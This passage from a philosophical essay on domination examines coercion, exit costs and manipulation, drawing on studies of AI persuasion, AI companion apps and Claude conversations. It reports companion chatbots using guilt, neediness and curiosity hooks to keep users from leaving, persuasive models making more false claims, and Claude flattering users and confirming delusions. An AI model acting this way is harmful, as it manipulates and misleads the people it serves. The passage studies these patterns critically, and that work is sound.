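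The assumption that the prosecutor must report what he finds is realistic in some settings. In *Brady v. Maryland*, the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals accept a clinical trial only if researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobbyist who commissions research to influence a politician. If both are rational, the lobbyist generally pays for a study that reveals everything or for no study at all. Where industries do fund slanted studies, one likely explanation is that the people they hope to influence are not fully rational.

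The prosecutor also needs to know what the judge initially believes. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a less experienced prosecutor who doesn't know how many defendants are guilty, only that the court convicts 40% of them.

### Whether the judge is worse off

Counting the verdicts for 100 defendants shows who loses from the prosecutor's design.

| Investigation | Convictions | Right verdicts | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted |
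|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Designed by the prosecutor | 60 | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Fully revealing | 30 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The judge is right 70 times whether or not the prosecutor investigates, so by her own standard the investigation neither harms nor helps her. It doesn't help because the evidence changes her verdict only in cases where it leaves her exactly undecided. She makes 30 more mistakes than she would with full information. The 30 innocent people in prison are much worse off than they would be if nobody had investigated.

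The right comparison depends on what the person would otherwise have known. The prosecutor gives the court evidence it would not have had, so it seems fair to compare the result with what would have happened without an investigation. Rosa's daughter threw away a letter that was on its way to Rosa, so we should compare Rosa's choice with the one she would have made after reading it. The same goes for someone who cuts a person off from other sources and then supplies true facts of his own choosing. He can't defend himself by saying that she is no worse informed than if he had said nothing, since she would have learned more if he hadn't cut her off.

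The judge isn't dominated in London and Heidari's sense. Her verdicts still depend on her values, since the prosecutor would lose nearly all of his extra convictions if she required stricter proof. Nor can he get any particular defendant convicted whenever he wants, because his investigation clears 40 of the defendants. But without lying, he gets twice as many convictions as a fully revealing investigation would produce.

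### Political information on a platform

In London and Heidari's example of political misinformation, the person who decides what a social media platform displays could use every method described so far. False stories about a candidate mislead voters about the value of voting for her, and a false report that some voters are not registered misleads those voters about their ability to vote. Leaving a small party out of the feed hides an option. The same person could also show only true stories, selecting those that hurt one side.

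Users of the platform are in a weaker position than the judge in one respect, because they usually don't know the rule that selects what they see. They can't correct for a slant if they don't know its direction or strength. But they talk to friends and read other things, whereas in the basic model the judge has only the prosecutor's evidence.

The operator's aim also matters. A campaign that would otherwise lose by 49 votes to 51 can win by changing two votes in every hundred. The operator would then have decided the election, although the other 98 people voted as they would have anyway. That is serious power over a society, even if the operator controls no individual voter.

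### Experiments on persuasion by conversational AI

Randomized experiments can show how strongly information influences people. Much of the recent evidence concerns conversations with AI models instructed to argue for a particular view.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that tried to persuade them of a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the versions tested, they moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among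 people who disagreed at the start.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI models with people in four experiments, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. The control group chatted with an AI model about something unrelated to politics.

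| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | Further shift produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions, and they chose the issues. When 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, they were still 4.1 points behind. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers restricted it to a debater's message length and writing speed. This cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, both human and AI, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinion moved.

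The earlier experiments also suggest that the amount of information matters. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence worked better than telling it to use stories or appeal to moral values. Giving it details about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average, which is surprisingly little given how much people worry about personalized political messages.

In those earlier conversations, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when its instructions emphasised information, and 78% otherwise. But the falsehoods don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader was saying false things. These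 results suggest that someone can change opinions substantially by presenting many true facts that favour one side.

The effects mostly faded. In the 2025 work, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the 2,782 who rated their attitudes again, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

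One of the 2026 experiments measured people's behavior as well as their opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and could no longer detect an effect from either conversation.

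### What an average shift shows about one person

These experiments are good evidence that a stranger can change many people's opinions with one short conversation. They provide much less evidence about control of a particular person. An average shift of 13 points could mean everybody moved by 13 points, or that one person in five moved by 65 and nobody else moved. An experiment can't easily distinguish these, because the researchers never see the same person both with and without the conversation.

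In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who had opposed the AI's position supported it after a conversation of about 14 minutes. That is a striking result for such a short conversation, but more than half still did not support it. The experiments also don't show whether the same people would have followed the AI to the opposite view, as domination would require. The outcomes were a rating on a scale and a donation of less than a pound, which are much easier to influence than a decision about where to live.

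But the experiments may understate what a dominating agent can do over time. Rosa's daughter has been talking with her for years, and we can infer little about the effect of hundreds of conversations from the effect of one. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect. Their participants were paid volunteers who could go back to their usual sources of information when the study ended, which someone who lives with the persuader may not be able to do.

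### How rival sources limit control

Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that once the judge has seen an incriminating result, even a little more information would help her, because she is exactly undecided and any further clue can determine her verdict.

Suppose the judge can also question a witness who is right 60% of the time and whom the prosecutor doesn't control. If the prosecutor keeps his old design, it still incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones. The witness points to guilt for 18 of the guilty and 12 of the innocent. The judge convicts those 30 and acquits the rest, so convictions fall from 60 to 30.

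A prosecutor who knows about the witness will change the investigation. The evidence must now be strong enough to convict even when the witness says the defendant is innocent, so 60% of the people it incriminates must be guilty. He can therefore incriminate only 20 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones. The judge convicts all 50 and is right in 80 cases out of 100, up from 70. The witness never changes a verdict in this version, but ten more innocent people go free because the prosecutor knows the judge can ask the witness.

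An unreliable source can therefore be a check on someone who controls the rest of a person's information, but only if the source is independent of them. If Rosa's son hears about her finances only from his sister, he will repeat what she told him, and Rosa will feel more certain of something false. The same problem can arise when opposing political campaigns use AI models from one company. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the company could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

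A rival source also has to reach the person and be believed. Rosa could find out about the flat by ringing the landlord, and she could discover the lie about her savings by reading a bank statement. To find out whether her daughter controls what Rosa knows, we should ask who answers the phone, who opens the post and whether Rosa ever sees her friends alone. A friend might be more persuasive than the experiments suggest, because everyone in them was talking to a stranger, and people may give more weight to someone they know and trust. But the daughter has that advantage too, and Rosa may never think to check what her daughter says.

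## Control through circumstances: threats, dependence and the cost of leaving

A person who knows everything about her options can still lose control of her choice if somebody else decides what those options are and what they cost. Suppose Rosa has read the landlord's letter and her own bank statements, and her daughter tells her no lies. The daughter now wants her in option D, the room in the daughter's house. She has three ways to get her there:

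- **removing an option**, for example by talking the landlord out of renting Rosa the flat;
- **attaching a penalty**, by telling Rosa that the family will stop seeing her if she lives anywhere else;
- **controlling something Rosa needs**, such as the shopping and the lifts to the doctor, and providing it only in D.

Removing only the flat would achieve little, because Rosa could still keep her house or choose the sheltered housing. But it would already wrong her by London and Heidari's test, which permits an interaction only if, for every life in *M* beforehand, the person can still reach one at least as good by her own values. Removing the flat fails this test because no other option gives her at least 6 for independence and 7 for closeness. Removing the cottage would pass, since her house is better on both goals.

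The other two methods are more powerful. The table leaves the flat available and again gives invented scores for independence and closeness to family.

| Option | As things stand | If the daughter ends contact | If she also stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: her own house | 9, 3 | 9, 0 | 2, 0 |
| B: a flat in her daughter's street | 6, 7 | 6, 0 | 2, 0 |
| C: sheltered housing | 5, 6 | 5, 0 | 5, 0 |
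| D: a room in her daughter's house | 3, 9 | 3, 9 | 3, 9 |
| E: a cottage on the coast | 8, 2 | 8, 0 | 2, 0 |

If the daughter only threatens to end contact, *M* shrinks to A and D. Rosa can keep her independence or her family, but can no longer choose a compromise between them. If the daughter also threatens to stop helping, D outranks the house, the flat and the cottage. Only the sheltered housing (C) still competes with D, because staff there would do the shopping. To leave Rosa with only D, the daughter would also have to remove C, perhaps by refusing to release the deposit from the bank account she manages.

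Rosa would then move into D, and by her own values she would be right to. London and Heidari point out that threats work only when they touch something a person values. This is consistent with the definition of domination, in which the person complies regardless of her values, because Rosa's daughter can choose a threat to suit Rosa's values. If Rosa had cared about her garden and not her grandchildren, her daughter could have threatened the garden and still determined where Rosa lives.

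### Nozick's account of coercion

Most philosophers call this sort of pressure coercion, and the modern debate about it began with an article that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion gives a simplified version of his conditions. P coerces Q if and only if:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing something, *A*;
2. P communicates a claim to Q;
3. the claim indicates that if Q does *A*, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing *A* less desirable to Q than not doing it;
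4. Q finds the claim credible;
5. Q does not do *A*;
6. part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

The last two conditions mean that coercion occurs only if the person complies, and does so because of the threat. Kiener's *Coercion* describes a man who thinks a robber's gun is fake but hands over his money out of pity. On Nozick's account, the robber hasn't coerced him. Other philosophers, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that can fail. Nozick's account is more useful for judging domination, because domination also depends on what the person ends up doing.

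Nozick's account of coercion also leaves out direct force, such as locking somebody in. Older writers included it. J. R. Lucas took imprisonment as the standard case and defined force by what happens to a man no matter how stubbornly he resists. Force is a poor way to make someone perform a particular action, but a very good way to prevent many actions. If Rosa's daughter locked the front door, she would control where her mother spent the day without having to influence her mother's will. London and Heidari count both force and threats as coercion.

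### Telling a threat from an offer

Nozick's third condition is harder to apply than it looks, because threats and offers have the same structure. A robber will hurt you unless you pay, and a travel agent will withhold a holiday unless you pay. We tell them apart by comparing what happens if you refuse with a baseline. Refusing the robber leaves you worse off than you would normally be, while refusing the travel agent leaves you no worse off than normal.

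"Normally" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since nobody should beat the man at all. Nozick judges the proposal against whichever course of events the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the owner is threatening him.

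Alan Wertheimer instead ties the baseline to what the person is entitled to. Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, illustrates this with two pharmacists adapted from Wertheimer. In each case a man urgently needs medicine and the pharmacist won't hand it over for less than $50. One runs a private shop and is charging a reasonable price. The other works for a public service that is supposed to dispense the medicine free, and wants the $50 as a bribe. The man faces the same choice in both cases, but only the corrupt pharmacist coerces him, because he is already entitled to free medicine from the public service. This is true even if the corrupt pharmacist has taken bribes from everyone for years and people expect it.

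Nozick's and Wertheimer's baselines differ in a case Garnett calls Personal Ultimatum. A woman is so in love with her partner that she can't imagine a worthwhile life without him. He doesn't feel the same and finds her religious practices irritating. He tells her he will leave unless she cuts ties with her religious community. She pleads with him, but he won't change his mind, and she gives in.

This seems to be coercion on Nozick's account. She expects and wants the relationship to continue, so his leaving would put her below the baseline she prefers, and she gives up her community to stop him from going. It isn't coercion on Wertheimer's account, because she has no right to his company. Garnett thinks both accounts are partly right. He argues that "coercion" names both a wrong, which involves violating someone's rights, and a bad, which is being subject to another person's will. The partner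 may be within his rights, but her life goes worse because he has this power over her and uses it.

We can leave much of this dispute aside when we ask about domination. London and Heidari follow Wertheimer in counting a threat as coercive only if the person making it has no independent right to carry it out, but their definition of domination doesn't require this. Rosa's daughter has no duty to do her mother's shopping forever, so by Wertheimer's baseline she might threaten to stop without coercing Rosa. If she uses that threat to settle where Rosa lives, whom Rosa sees and how Rosa spends her money, the daughter may still dominate her. The partner's ultimatum is weaker evidence of domination, because it concerns one demand and we don't know whether the woman facing it would give in to others.

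The baseline also matters when deciding whether to hold someone to an agreement or excuse something they did under pressure. Wertheimer accepts that different baselines suit different questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. He also requires that the victim was entitled to give in. Someone who damages a car to save his arm therefore has an excuse, but someone who kills to save his flowers from being trampled does not.

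Some philosophers think that even a genuine offer can coerce. Joel Feinberg imagines a millionaire who offers to pay for life-saving treatment for a poor woman's child if she sleeps with him. The millionaire did not cause the illness or the poverty, but Feinberg thinks his offer coerces her because the alternative is unacceptable. David Zimmerman sets a stricter condition in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). On Kiener's account of his view, an offer coerces if the person who makes it also prevents the other from being in a better position, as when someone offers a badly paid job while keeping the worker from looking elsewhere. Zimmerman's condition helps identify domination because it draws attention to how the person came to have so few options and whether the agent is keeping things that way.

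### What leaving would cost

Threats like the daughter's work only if the person threatened can't easily get elsewhere what the other party might withdraw. The neorepublican Frank Lovett measures a person's dependence on a relationship by its exit cost, which is what she would lose by leaving.

Suppose staying in a relationship is worth 60 to a person, life outside it would be worth 50, and getting out would cost her 30. If she left, she would end up with 50 − 30 = 20. So she will accept any demand that leaves her with more than 20, which means any demand with a burden below 40. If leaving cost only 5, she would have 45 after leaving, and the limit would be 15. In general, if *S* is the value of staying, *O* the value of life outside and *c* the exit cost, she accepts a demand with burden *d* as long as

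$$d < S - O + c.$$

The part of this limit up to 10 is harmless. She would accept burdens of that size even if she could leave without losing anything, because the relationship would still be no worse than life without it. People often accept such burdens from friends and employers they could easily leave. The worrying range is from 10 to 40. A demand of 25 would leave her with 35, which is much less than the 50 she could have had if she had never got involved, but more than the 20 she would get by leaving now.

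The formula also shows how someone could increase their power. Raising the exit cost by 10 raises the limit by 10, and so does making life outside worse by 10, for instance by driving away the friends she could have stayed with. Making the relationship better by 10 has the same effect, so a high limit doesn't prove that anyone has behaved badly. We also need to know where the limit came from. In Personal Ultimatum, the woman's exit cost is enormous simply because she is in love. If her partner had also persuaded her to give up her job and put her savings in his name, he would have created part of that cost himself.

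Her choice depends on how much she believes she would lose by leaving. If she would lose 5 but thinks she would lose 30, she will accept the same demands as someone who really would lose 30. The calculation also measures everything on one scale, which London and Heidari avoid. A person who can't say how much money would make up for losing her children may have no exact limit, only some demands she would clearly accept and others she would clearly refuse.

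A threat can control someone without being spoken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination describes a boss who can fire people at will. He has never threatened a particular employee, but she has seen him fire others, so she does whatever he tells her. This doesn't meet Nozick's second condition, because the boss hasn't communicated anything to her about losing her job. London and Heidari allow for implicit threats, and under their definition of domination it doesn't matter whether he says anything, as long as she does what he wants. To find an unspoken threat, we have to ask what the person expects to happen if she refuses, and why she expects it.

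### Migrant workers in the United Arab Emirates

The effect of barriers to leaving is hard to observe directly, because people who can leave easily usually differ in other ways from people who can't. A reform in the United Arab Emirates came close to an experiment. Migrants make up about 96% of the country's private workforce, and under the *kafala* sponsorship system, each migrant worker's visa ties him to one employer. Until 2011, a worker whose contract had ended needed a certificate from his old employer to take a job with a new one. Without it, he had to renew his contract or leave the country for at least six months. Some employers reportedly charged substantial fees for the certificate. From January 2011, workers whose contracts had expired could change employers without it, but they still needed permission to move mid-contract.

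Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015) combined the government's contract records with payroll data from January 2009 to October 2012 on 427,265 workers at 20,366 firms. Their paper, *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, is a draft of the article they published the following year as *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets*. They followed each worker for three months before and after the month his contract expired, and compared those whose contracts ended before the reform with those whose contracts ended after it. Contracts usually lasted three years, so most of these workers had signed theirs before there was any serious discussion of the reform, and whether a contract expired in late 2010 or early 2011 was largely a matter of luck.

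Before the reform, pay did not rise when a contract expired. After the reform, it rose by about 11% in real terms in the three months following expiry, or roughly $33 on average earnings of around $300 a month. The researchers found no sign that people were working longer hours to earn the extra pay.

Most of the workers who gained from the reform did not change employers. The reform raised the chance of changing employers at the end of a contract by only about two percentage points, which more than doubled the previous rate but left it very low. Workers became more likely to stay with their old firm, because far fewer of them left the country. Employers most likely had to pay more to keep people who could now go elsewhere. In the calculation above, *c* fell and employers could no longer impose as large a burden. Naidu and colleagues estimate that firms had been paying these workers about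 56% of what their work added to output, and that the share rose to as much as 73%.

The 11% estimate is somewhat uncertain because the reform also changed who left the country, and the researchers couldn't see what those people would have earned. When they made extreme assumptions about the missing workers, the effect ranged from 3% to 18%.

The reform also hurt people outside the country. Firms with more contracts expiring after it hired fewer new migrants and started them on pay about 3% lower, though the pay result was less reliable. The economist Glen Weyl argues that restrictions on migrants in the Gulf are desirable overall because the workers earn much more there than at home. That is a serious argument about whether to keep the system, but it doesn't show that the workers are free of control. Someone who gains a lot from entering a relationship may have more reason to put up with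 the other party's demands.

The study is very good evidence that exit costs give employers power, but it measures that power in wages. It doesn't show whether employers could also decide where workers went on their day off or whom they could see. These questions matter most for domestic workers, many of whom live in their employer's home, but the contract data left them out because they come under a different ministry.

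### Coercive control at home

In an intimate relationship, the controlling partner often wants obedience itself. He may decide what she wears, whom she phones and how long she takes at the shops, without making any money from it. This is one reason to distinguish domination from exploitation, which London and Heidari limit to material advantage.

In John Stuart Mill's England, the law gave a husband everything his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him. Mill concluded that there was some ground for regarding everything she did as done under coercion. His conclusion applies even to the many wives whose husbands never made a threat, because a wife with no property and no right to leave would have known that her husband could demand almost anything of her.

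Reforms that make it easier to leave can help people who stay. Naidu and colleagues compare their results with those of Peters (1986), who found that no-fault divorce increased settlement payments without appreciably increasing the number of divorces. As with the migrant workers, people seem to have got better terms because they could leave, even though few more of them did. The comparison is limited, because a settlement is money, and easier divorce does little for someone whose partner will become violent if she tries to leave.

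English law made this kind of control a separate crime in Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015, which created an offence of controlling or coercive behaviour in an intimate or family relationship. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim, and the defendant must have known or ought to have known that it would. A serious effect can be fear of violence on at least two occasions, or alarm or distress that substantially disrupts the victim's daily life.

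The offence is closer to domination than Nozick's account of coercion is, because it concerns a course of conduct, while Nozick analyses one threat aimed at one action. A man who checks his partner's phone every night and sulks for days when she sees her sister may never do anything that would look like coercion on its own. But the offence differs from domination. A wife who obeys in everything without fear or distress may be dominated, yet her husband's conduct might not meet the legal test. A man can also terrify his partner repeatedly without controlling what she does.

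A victim's skill at avoiding trouble can hide the control. The philosopher M. Victoria Costa objects to theories that find domination only where someone has interfered or tried to, because they miss women who prevent interference through seduction, ingratiation or avoidance. If a woman stops seeing her friends before her husband has to object, an observer will see no threat or argument. London and Heidari's definition can cover her case if his wishes and his power over her circumstances explain why she stopped. If she started seeing her friends again when he was away for a month, that would support this explanation.

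### Online services that people cannot do without

London and Heidari apply the same reasoning to companies. As more of life moves online, some services become gateways that people must use to take part. In their example, one firm controls access to job openings because most vacancies appear only on its site. It can then require applicants to hand over more and more sensitive personal data, and anyone who refuses can't see those jobs.

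Here the exit cost is the value of the openings an applicant would miss. If employers also advertise elsewhere, she loses little by refusing, and the firm can't ask for much. If they don't, she may hand over her medical history to find work, even though she values her privacy. A clearer privacy notice wouldn't help her, because she already knows exactly what the firm will do with the data.

London and Heidari say that such a firm could exert coercive force on its users, but the case is less clear than their other example, ransomware. Ransomware criminals lock a person out of her own files and demand a fee to let her back in. She already had a right to the files, so this is a threat by any baseline. The job site never owed her its listings in the same way, and its owners could reply that, like the private pharmacist, they are only setting terms for what they provide. By Wertheimer's baseline,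 the site's demand is a threat if people are entitled to look for work without giving up this sort of data. A society might well decide that they are, once there is no other way to find a job.

The firm does not necessarily dominate the applicant. It can make her disclose things she would rather keep private, but it doesn't control which job she takes or how she otherwise lives. It would have much more power over her if it could keep changing its terms after she came to depend on the site, or if it also decided which openings to show her.

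## Control through emotion, habit and the presentation of options

Rosa could know the truth about every home on her list, face no threats, and still move somewhere she wouldn't choose on reflection. London and Heidari's definition of domination allows for this because it covers information, circumstances, and "some other factor" that might affect the choice. Many such factors change how a person feels when she decides or which option takes the least effort.

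Suppose Rosa has narrowed her choice to the flat in her daughter's street and the sheltered housing across town. The flat still serves both of her goals better. Her daughter, who would rather not have her mother so close, could without lying use any of these methods to get Rosa to choose the sheltered housing.

| Method | What the daughter does | What Rosa wants at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | Says how tired she would be with her mother so near | To stop feeling like a burden |
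| Fear | Mentions the flat's steep stairs whenever Rosa is about to sign | To feel safe |
| Flattery | Calls her wonderfully sensible whenever she praises the sheltered housing | To keep her daughter's good opinion |
| Habit | Takes her to lunch there every Tuesday for months | To do what feels familiar |
| Default | Puts her name down, so that she moves in unless she cancels | To leave things as they are |
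| Obstruction | Asks her to find ten years of paperwork before they discuss the flat | To avoid the bother |
| Fatigue | Raises the subject every evening | To have a quiet evening |

If Rosa signs a tenancy to get a quiet evening, she gives up some independence and some closeness to her family for years, which she wouldn't do if she thought it over. There is nothing wrong with wanting a quiet evening, but by signing she acts on a passing preference against her considered values.

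We can call this set-preserving influence, because it changes what a person picks without removing or worsening any option. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly holds that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and perverts the way she decides, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026). A lie can also be set-preserving, but the methods in the table can work even on someone who has all the facts.

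Some of these methods can turn into control over circumstances. An hour of paperwork hardly changes what the flat is worth to Rosa, but a month of it might put the flat out of her reach. If her daughter refuses to speak to her for days whenever Rosa mentions the flat, the daughter has attached a penalty to it.

We also need to check whether the feeling is a good reason. If Rosa cares a great deal about not tiring her daughter, her daughter has told her something relevant, and the list of Rosa's goals was incomplete. A week at a friend's house would help show whether she cares that much, because guilt her daughter has stirred up will probably fade.

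Repetition can make a weak method powerful. Suppose Rosa has a one-in-ten chance of giving in each evening her daughter raises the subject, and her resistance never weakens. The chance that she holds out for 30 evenings is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so she will almost certainly give in within a month if her daughter asks every evening. If her resistance does weaken, as the philosopher Michael Cholbi thinks can happen to people who have to keep resisting, she will probably give in sooner. Her daughter can ask again after every refusal and needs Rosa to agree only once, because the tenancy is binding. If Rosa could cancel it as easily as she signed it, her daughter would have to persuade her again every day.

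### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers usually discuss these methods as manipulation, which they distinguish from rational persuasion and coercion. They disagree about what else defines manipulation.

Some hold that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this would fit hypnosis and subliminal advertising if they worked as well as people imagine, but it fits hardly anything that Rosa's daughter does. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation more broadly, as influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A teenager who nags for a new phone is a counterexample, because the parent knows what the teenager is doing. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would include dressing smartly for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking.

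Another account treats manipulation as trickery. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the norms that govern them. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, for example, Iago leads Othello into false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy. A guilt trip also fits if it makes someone feel guiltier than is warranted. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Noggle's account as the most influential but rejects it. Peer pressure is a difficult case for the account, because a boy who starts smoking so that his friends won't despise him may be right that they otherwise would.

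A third account focuses on pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Not all manipulation involves pressure, since Iago can mislead Othello without making him worse off for refusing anything. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that it is one kind of manipulation.

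Noggle later tried to unite trickery and pressure, arguing in 2025 that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads someone to choose against their own better judgement. His account is close to London and Heidari's contrast between passing preferences and considered values, and it describes Rosa's quiet evening well. But it may not fit the patient, who could reasonably decide that keeping his doctor's goodwill is worth taking a pill.

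Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation, and Anne Barnhill suggests that it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that worries us. Barnhill's approach seems best for judging domination. If Rosa's daughter raised the subject every night until Rosa gave in to get some sleep, those facts matter whether or not we call them manipulation. Manipulation also does not always work against a person's values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision.

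### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companies can use the same methods on people they never meet. Researchers call interface designs that do this "dark patterns". London and Heidari point out that a dark pattern may arrange a choice so that the user picks something better for the company but worse by the user's own values, without communicating anything false. For example, an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price" relies on embarrassment, and a service that lets people delete their accounts only from a desktop browser relies on obstruction.

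Both examples come from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which examines a newer technique. AI companions are chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support. The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three collections of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share was higher in longer conversations. When a user says goodbye, the software can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to respond.

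The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. They had a language model play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and say goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each app, and two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They classed 59% of replies as manipulative for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4% across these five apps. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and sold no premium add-ons at the time, produced no manipulative replies.

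De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 adults to measure the effect of such replies. Each participant talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, then sent a farewell picked from a list. Jessie gave one of six randomly assigned replies. Participants could then end the conversation or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average further time | Average further messages |
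|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-play of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The most effective reply held something back and made no claim about Jessie's feelings. It seems to have worked because it made people curious. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five manipulative replies, but not why they spent more time. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects, though guilt has little chance to develop in a 15-minute acquaintance.

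The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept talking after a manipulative reply. About 75% of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% replied politely. Some of them kept talking out of politeness. One participant kept reassuring the chatbot and told it to take care of itself.

These are strong results for such simple messages, but getting people to stay an extra minute and a half is far from getting them to do whatever a company wants. Participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so we don't know that leaving mattered to them. People who had set their own daily limit on an app would make a better test. The tactics may also lose a company users later. In a further experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that the tactics made people more inclined to stop using an app, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

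It is also unclear whose goals these messages serve. Most of the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, so their owners have a reason to prolong conversations. But the study examined only the companions' messages, not the instructions or training behind them. A model trained on human conversation might beg someone to stay even if nobody planned it.

### When people hand over the choice

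Users sometimes ask for the influence themselves. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's AI model Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models summarise the conversations instead of reading them themselves. The models also rated the risk that each conversation could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, using a separate rating of absent, mild, moderate or severe for each.

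| Risk | What a severe case looks like | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but the risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development. In some conversations, Claude wrote out dozens of romantic messages in full and told the user how many hours to wait before sending them. Some users came back to say they regretted sending a message and that "it wasn't me".

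In most of these conversations, the user started the pattern. People asked what to do, what to say and whether they were in the wrong, and they seldom objected to the answers. Anthropic concludes that users gave up their judgement voluntarily rather than being "passively manipulated", and that Claude obliged when it could have redirected them. Anthropic has an obvious interest in describing its own product this way. The evidence supports the claim that users asked, but Claude contributed too. It most often put users' beliefs at risk by enthusiastically agreeing with them, and these conversations usually became more extreme as they went on.

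Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got better ratings than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had made a value judgement or taken an action that didn't fit their values. This seems to reflect the difference between a passing preference and a considered one, though the comparison is partly circular because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. Users who had apparently come to believe something false still gave high ratings, and they had no reason to regret the belief if they didn't know it was false.

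Conversation data have serious limits as evidence about control. The researchers couldn't follow a person from one conversation to the next, and they usually couldn't see what the person valued or what they did afterwards. A man who asks Claude to write a message to his girlfriend may rewrite it, delete it, or send it and be glad he did. If he regrets sending it, he may never tell Claude. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in about 5 conversations in 10,000, and signs of regretted actions in about 2 in 10,000, but they think the true rates are probably higher. The data also don't show what these people would have done without Claude, and some might have asked a friend who gave worse advice.

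The ratings are also rough. The model that produced them was within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a one-level error can mean rating a moderate case as severe.

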